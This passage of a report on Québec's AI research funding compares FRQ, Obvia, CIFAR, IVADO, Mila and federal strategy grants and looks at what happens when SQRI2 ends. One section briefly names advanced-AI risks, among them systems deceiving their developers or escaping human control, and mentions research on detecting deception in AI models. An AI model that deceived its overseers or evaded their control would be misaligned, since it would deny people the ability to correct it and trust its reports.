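The more likely problem is that some questions are never the subject of a call. The Ministry of Public Security asked how criminals use AI and how well institutions, including the police, respond. It did not ask about the risks of police using AI, so a researcher studying police use of facial recognition, for example, would have to find money elsewhere.

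Obvia receives about $3 million a year, while the chair and the fraud grant together cost about $505,000 a year, including indirect costs. Most of this funding therefore goes to a network that runs its own research programme, although the FRQ chose its general subject. Obvia's members have also criticised the government that funds the network. In the 2025 status report, the law researchers complained that Québec had passed few laws on AI, and added that some people saw its recent ethical frameworks as so soft that they amounted to a refusal to legislate.

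In the same report, Langlois warned of a growing threat to academic freedom and scientific independence, but she was writing about attacks on science internationally and did not blame ministry-sponsored research.

### AI governance and the safety of advanced AI

The FRQ funds research on AI governance, including Martineau's project on professional inspections and Gautrais's AI policy for Alloprof. Regulation is also one of the required themes of Roberge and Tchehouali's chair. Most of this work concerns how organisations should use the AI systems they already have.

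Research on the safety of advanced AI is harder to find. This field covers risks such as very capable systems deceiving their developers, escaping human control or helping people carry out large-scale attacks. None of the six projects in Obvia's sixth round is about these risks, and neither is the French-language chair. The fraud project comes closest, because it deals with criminal misuse of AI and has to anticipate what future systems will make possible.

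Langlois's introduction to the status report mentions the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of the risks of advanced AI led by Yoshua Bengio. She notes that experts reacted to it in different ways and credits it with starting a debate. But safety from such risks is not one of Obvia's seven themes, and Obvia's recommendations to the federal government focused on skills, culture, the environment and public trust.

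Some safety research may still receive FRQ money through the general competitions. For example, a doctoral student at Mila could win an ordinary scholarship in nature and technologies for a project on detecting deception in AI models, and the programme's name would not identify the award as AI safety funding.

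## FRQ awards beside federal and other provincial money, 2017 to 2026

The largest grants for AI research in Québec come from outside the FRQ. The federal government funds chairs at Mila and IVADO's main research programme, and the province's economy ministry funds both organisations directly. FRQ awards are mostly smaller, and many go to students. A research group can draw on all of these sources at once.

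### The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy

The federal government launched the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in 2017 with $125 million to attract and keep AI researchers. It chose CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to lead the strategy. CIFAR runs the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and coordinates the three national AI institutes: Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

A chairholder is a university professor who works with one of the institutes and receives long-term funding through CIFAR. By June 2023 the programme had recruited more than 125 researchers, half of them from abroad, according to *Le gouvernement du Canada investit dans la recherche sur l'utilisation responsable* (2023) from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge of the strategy. The institutes had also trained more than 1,600 graduate students and postdoctoral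 researchers.

Ottawa renewed the strategy in 2021 with $443.8 million and added $174 million in late 2024. The 2021 money was also meant to encourage businesses to use AI. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists $208 million over ten years for CIFAR, $60 million for the institutes to help turn research into products, $40 million for computing and $8.6 million for technical standards.

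Mila receives federal money both through CIFAR and directly from ISED. CIFAR pays for the chairs and helps maintain Mila as a centre for research and training. ISED pays Mila to help companies, health organisations and non-profits develop and use AI, under a $28 million agreement that runs from April 2021 to March 2027. ISED expects this direct funding to produce innovations, employee skills and economic benefits, so a Mila professor who works on learning theory would probably gain much more from CIFAR's share.

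### R3AI

In June 2023 the federal government awarded Université de Montréal more than $124 million from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund for R3AI, IVADO's programme on robust, reasoning and responsible AI. The fund holds a competition every seven years. R3AI was one of 11 projects that shared $1.4 billion after an independent international peer review.

The grant averages about $17.7 million a year over seven years, nearly six times what Obvia receives from the FRQ and 35 times the FRQ's rate for a mature strategic cluster.

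IVADO is using part of the money to hire professors. A new cohort of more than 40 people will work at its five partner universities, according to IVADO's *Professors shaping the future of artificial intelligence in Canada* (2025). Under its rules for these posts, IVADO (2025) offers up to $175,000 per post for salary and benefits and contributes up to $100,000 to a start-up fund, an amount the university must at least match.

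The programme also supports research groups in ten areas, including neuroscience and AI. In June 2026 IVADO (2026) invited proposals for the groups it will fund from 2027 to 2030.

IVADO can pay postdoctoral researchers more than the FRQ, whose postdoctoral scholarship is worth $45,000 a year. IVADO's 2024-25 postdoctoral programme provided $60,000 in salary and $20,000 in research funds a year, and the supervisor had to add another $20,000 in salary.

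### AI for All

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. It includes $2.3 billion in spending, as Swensrude (2026) reported in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*. Much of the strategy is about businesses and infrastructure. For example, the government promised $700 million for computing for small and medium-sized companies and $500 million for a fund that can buy stakes in technology companies.

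Under ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the three national institutes will share $130 million for commercialisation, including support for researchers who start companies. Press totals are higher because they cover more. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported over $200 million for the institutes and the Canadian AI Safety Institute together. The safety institute, a government body, is due to receive $50 million of that.

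The government also plans to expand the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs to nearly 200 researchers. It put the current number at 130, while University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* put it at 143. The lower figure fits better with reports of about 70 new positions. The higher figure may include some people who no longer hold a chair, since CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) counts more than 140 appointments since the programme began. The government did not give a cost for the new chairs or specify how many would go to Mila.

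AI for All is also more closely related to the safety of advanced AI than Obvia's programme is. The government promised to support research on Canadian foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind many AI products) that have "safety at their core." It gave the example of LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 and Mila incubated.

Mila may soon receive more federal money, because the government has put it in charge of the strategy's work on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and change. On 17 September 2026 Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, said the backing would be "in the tens of millions" but declined to give a final number. Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, confirmed that the two sides were still negotiating, according to BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026).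 Mila has already announced a project with Mozilla to build open-source AI for businesses.

### Québec's direct grants

The Québec government pledged Mila up to $80 million over five years from 2018, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*.

In 2022 the government launched its SQRI2 innovation strategy, with a budget of more than $7.5 billion. It set aside $217.2 million for AI, of which $125 million was additional money (Mila, 2022). The $217.2 million covers university research and training, business projects, start-ups and work on AI's social effects. It averages about $43 million a year, close to the $50 million a year that the FRQ receives under SQRI2 for research in every field. The two sums may overlap, because the FRQ runs some of the AI programmes.

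The economy ministry has since announced three main grants:

- In April 2023 it gave Mila $21 million over three years, to develop a university research network and to train and attract researchers. Gouvernement du Québec's *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023) adds that the money should speed up the use of AI in business.
- In May 2024 it gave IVADO $8 million until 2026, for collaborative research, running costs and help for organisations that want to use AI. The details are in the Gouvernement du Québec's *Consolider l'écosystème québécois de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024).
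- In February 2026 it gave Mila $36 million, for much the same purposes as in 2023.

Mila's provincial support fell from as much as $16 million a year under the 2018 pledge to $7 million a year under the 2023 grant. The 2026 grant probably reverses some of that fall. It would provide $12 million a year if it also lasts three years, but neither Mila nor the ministry gave a term when they announced it.

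The Quebec government has also given more than $11 million to company-led AI and quantum projects after a call for projects under SQRI2. It ran the call with IVADO, industrial research groups and Confiance IA, an initiative on trustworthy AI, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Plus de 11 M$ pour soutenir l'intelligence artificielle québécoise*.

### The six IVADO chairs of 2025

In September 2025, IVADO announced six research chairs for 2025 to 2030 with the FRQ's support. The chairs are meant to advance R3AI's priorities, so they bring provincial money into a programme funded mainly by the federal government.

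| Chairholder | University | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Amine Mhedhbi | Polytechnique Montréal | Systems for managing several types of data together |
| Ayla Rigouts-Terryn | Université de Montréal | Linguistics and AI, including machine translation and languages with little data |
| Guillaume Dumas | Université de Montréal | Interactions between brains, with uses in psychiatry and AI |
| Marzia Angela Cremona | Université Laval | Statistical learning for complex biomedical and social data |
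| Warut Khern-am-nuai | McGill | The economics and ethics of AI |
| Joé T. Martineau | HEC Montréal | Organisational ethics and AI governance |

Rigouts-Terryn and Dumas are also members of Mila. Martineau leads the Obvia project on professional inspections.

IVADO did not announce the value of the chairs or the FRQ's share. It had first announced Martineau's chair in December 2024, and the chair's named backers are HEC Montréal, Confiance IA and IVADO, so the FRQ may have paid little or nothing towards it.

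The FRQ and IVADO put $1.5 million into three earlier chairs on diversity and equity in data science, or $500,000 each. Foutse Khomh used one to study quality assurance for machine learning software. IVADO lists the chairs' terms as 2019 to 2024, so each received about $100,000 a year. At that rate, all six new chairs would cost roughly $600,000 a year, slightly more than one dual chair in AI and health.

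### The main grants compared

The yearly figures below are simple averages. The two CIFAR grants cover the whole country, and Mila's share of them is unclear.

| Funder | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | CIFAR and the three institutes | First phase of the national strategy | $125 million | 2017–22 | $25 million |
| Ottawa | CIFAR | Chairs, research centres and training | $208 million | 2021–31 | $20.8 million |
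| Ottawa | Mila | Helping organisations use AI | $28 million | 2021–27 | $4.7 million |
| Ottawa | Université de Montréal, for IVADO | R3AI | $124 million | Seven years from 2023 | $17.7 million |
| Québec government | Mila | AI research | Up to $80 million | Five years from 2018 | Up to $16 million |
| Economy ministry | Mila | Research network, talent and business use | $21 million | Three years from 2023 | $7 million |
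| Economy ministry | IVADO | Collaborative research and running costs | $8 million | 2024–26 | About $4 million |
| Economy ministry | Mila | Research network, talent and business use | $36 million | From 2026 | Term not announced |
| FRQ | Obvia | Research on AI and society | $15 million | 2023–28 | $3 million |
| FRQ and economy ministry | Each 2023 dual chair | AI and health | $1.5 million | Three years | $500,000 |

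The table omits ordinary FRQ scholarships and professors' grants because the FRQ reports them by sector and programme, with no separate total for AI. Those for AI could easily exceed Obvia's grant. FRQ scholarships for 120 doctoral students in AI would cost $3 million a year, and the agency supports more than 2,000 doctoral students across all fields.

### How one group combines the money

Suppose a professor at Université de Montréal and Mila studies how brains and AI systems learn. The professor holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and belongs to UNIQUE, the neuroscience and AI cluster.

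Two doctoral students in the group hold FRQ scholarships worth a total of $50,000 a year. A third has a one-year UNIQUE scholarship of $15,000, and the professor has won a UNIQUE pilot grant of $40,000. IVADO provides $80,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, on the 2024-25 terms. These awards give the group $185,000 for the year, not counting the chair.

Most of this money is income for the trainees. Only $60,000 is for research, and $20,000 of that belongs to the postdoctoral researcher. The professor also owes that researcher $20,000 in salary, so the chair or another grant has to cover that salary and many of the group's other costs.

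An FRQ scholar who wins a federal doctoral scholarship of $40,000 a year receives $15,000 a year more, and the FRQ pays nothing while the federal scholarship lasts.

The FRQ might account for between $50,000 and $105,000 of the $185,000, depending on how much of UNIQUE's money comes from its FRQ grant. The FRQ is also the only funder in the example that pays students directly for projects they proposed.

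### Do the layers complement each other?

In a January 2026 brief to the provincial government, *Consultation pré-budgétaire 2026-2027*, the FRQ argued that its support for research centres allows their members to compete for federal project grants. Québec researchers won $740 million from the three federal research councils in 2023-24. This was 25.5% of the money the councils awarded, well above the province's share of Canada's population.

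This is weak evidence for the FRQ's effect, because Québec has several large research universities that would win federal grants anyway. The agency makes a better argument when it credits Québec's position in AI to more than 30 years of funding for research on subjects that researchers chose. The dedicated AI strategies began only in 2017, so the earlier work must have relied on general programmes. Those programmes could also support the next field before governments notice it.

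CIFAR concentrates on leading AI researchers, while the FRQ supports students, new professors and people in fields such as law. Without Obvia, much of the research on AI and society would have to compete for general grants.

Critics are more worried about the direct grants. Vincent Larivière, an information scientist at Université de Montréal, said that some of the money for AI and other strategic sectors in Québec's 2026-27 budget bypasses peer review and goes straight to organisations "deemed useful to the economy." Yves Gingras, a historian of science at Université du Québec à Montréal, said such investments favour places that already have plenty of resources. He added that paying a professor's salary without funding the necessary infrastructure leaves the university with a deficit. Both spoke to University Affairs for *Quebec makes 5-year, $392M investment in universities to drive economic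 growth*.

The funding overlaps most clearly in help for businesses. Ottawa's agreement with Mila and the province's grants to Mila and IVADO all fund it, and the $130 million in AI for All will add more. The organisations may serve different companies, but the governments do not explain in their announcements how the work is divided.

Montréal also receives a large share. Mila, four of IVADO's five universities and five of the six new chairholders are there. Université de Sherbrooke is not an IVADO partner, so a machine learning professor there could not hold one of IVADO's professorships.

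FRQ funding is less concentrated. Université Laval leads Obvia, which has members at 23 universities and colleges, and Sherbrooke is a partner in UNIQUE. The FRQ's support for the IVADO chairs does concentrate funding, though on a small scale. Larivière's complaint about peer review does not apply to the FRQ's open programmes or to R3AI, which had to win an international competition. It applies much better to the economy ministry's grants to Mila and IVADO.

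### The 2026-27 awards and the end of SQRI2

The FRQ announced $257.4 million in scholarships and grants for 2026-27, according to the McGill Reporter. That is about 3% less than the $265.3 million the FRQ announced a year earlier. The drop may be due to a tighter budget or to which multi-year programmes held competitions that year.

Neither figure is comparable with the $334.5 million that the FRQ awarded in all of 2024-25. The announcements seem to include some money that the FRQ will pay in later years. For instance, two McGill professors received $3 million each, the amount a mature cluster would get over six years.

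Competition for FRQ funding is strong. Applications for FRQ scholarships almost doubled, from 3,472 in 2016-17 to 6,873 in 2025-26, when fewer than 26% of applicants received an offer. Reviewers recommended 262 applications for the health sector's 2026-27 career awards, and the FRQ made 137 offers (FRQ, 2026).

Québec's 2026-27 budget gave the FRQ an extra $20 million over two years. Gingras was pleasantly surprised, but Larivière pointed out that the increase was a one-time measure and did not raise the agency's base budget.

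A larger problem comes when SQRI2 ends on 31 March 2027. The strategy's $50 million a year is about a fifth of the $242 million that the FRQ expected from its base budget and SQRI2 combined in 2026-27. The FRQ planned to spend the last year's money as follows:

- $18 million on scholarships
- $15.3 million on research centres and clusters
- $16.7 million on research into major social challenges, including Obvia's work

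Obvia's current grant runs until 2028, a year longer than the strategy that helps pay for it.

Scholarships also depend on temporary money. SQRI2 raised the doctoral award from $20,000 to $21,000 a year, and a separate $10 million a year from the finance minister helped raise it to $25,000. The minister's funding ends after 2027-28, so a student who starts a doctorate in 2029 can't count on today's rate.

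In its January brief, the FRQ asked the government to extend SQRI2 by a year, make the $10 million permanent and raise its base budget from $192 million to $194 million in 2027-28. It argued that the government would struggle to consult researchers and prepare a good new strategy in time, with an election due in October 2026. The $20 million in the budget is well below the $50 million the FRQ wanted for 2027-28 alone, and it is unclear whether the government will extend SQRI2 or replace it. The FRQ is due to announce its next scholarships at the end of April 2027, about four weeks after SQRI2 expires.
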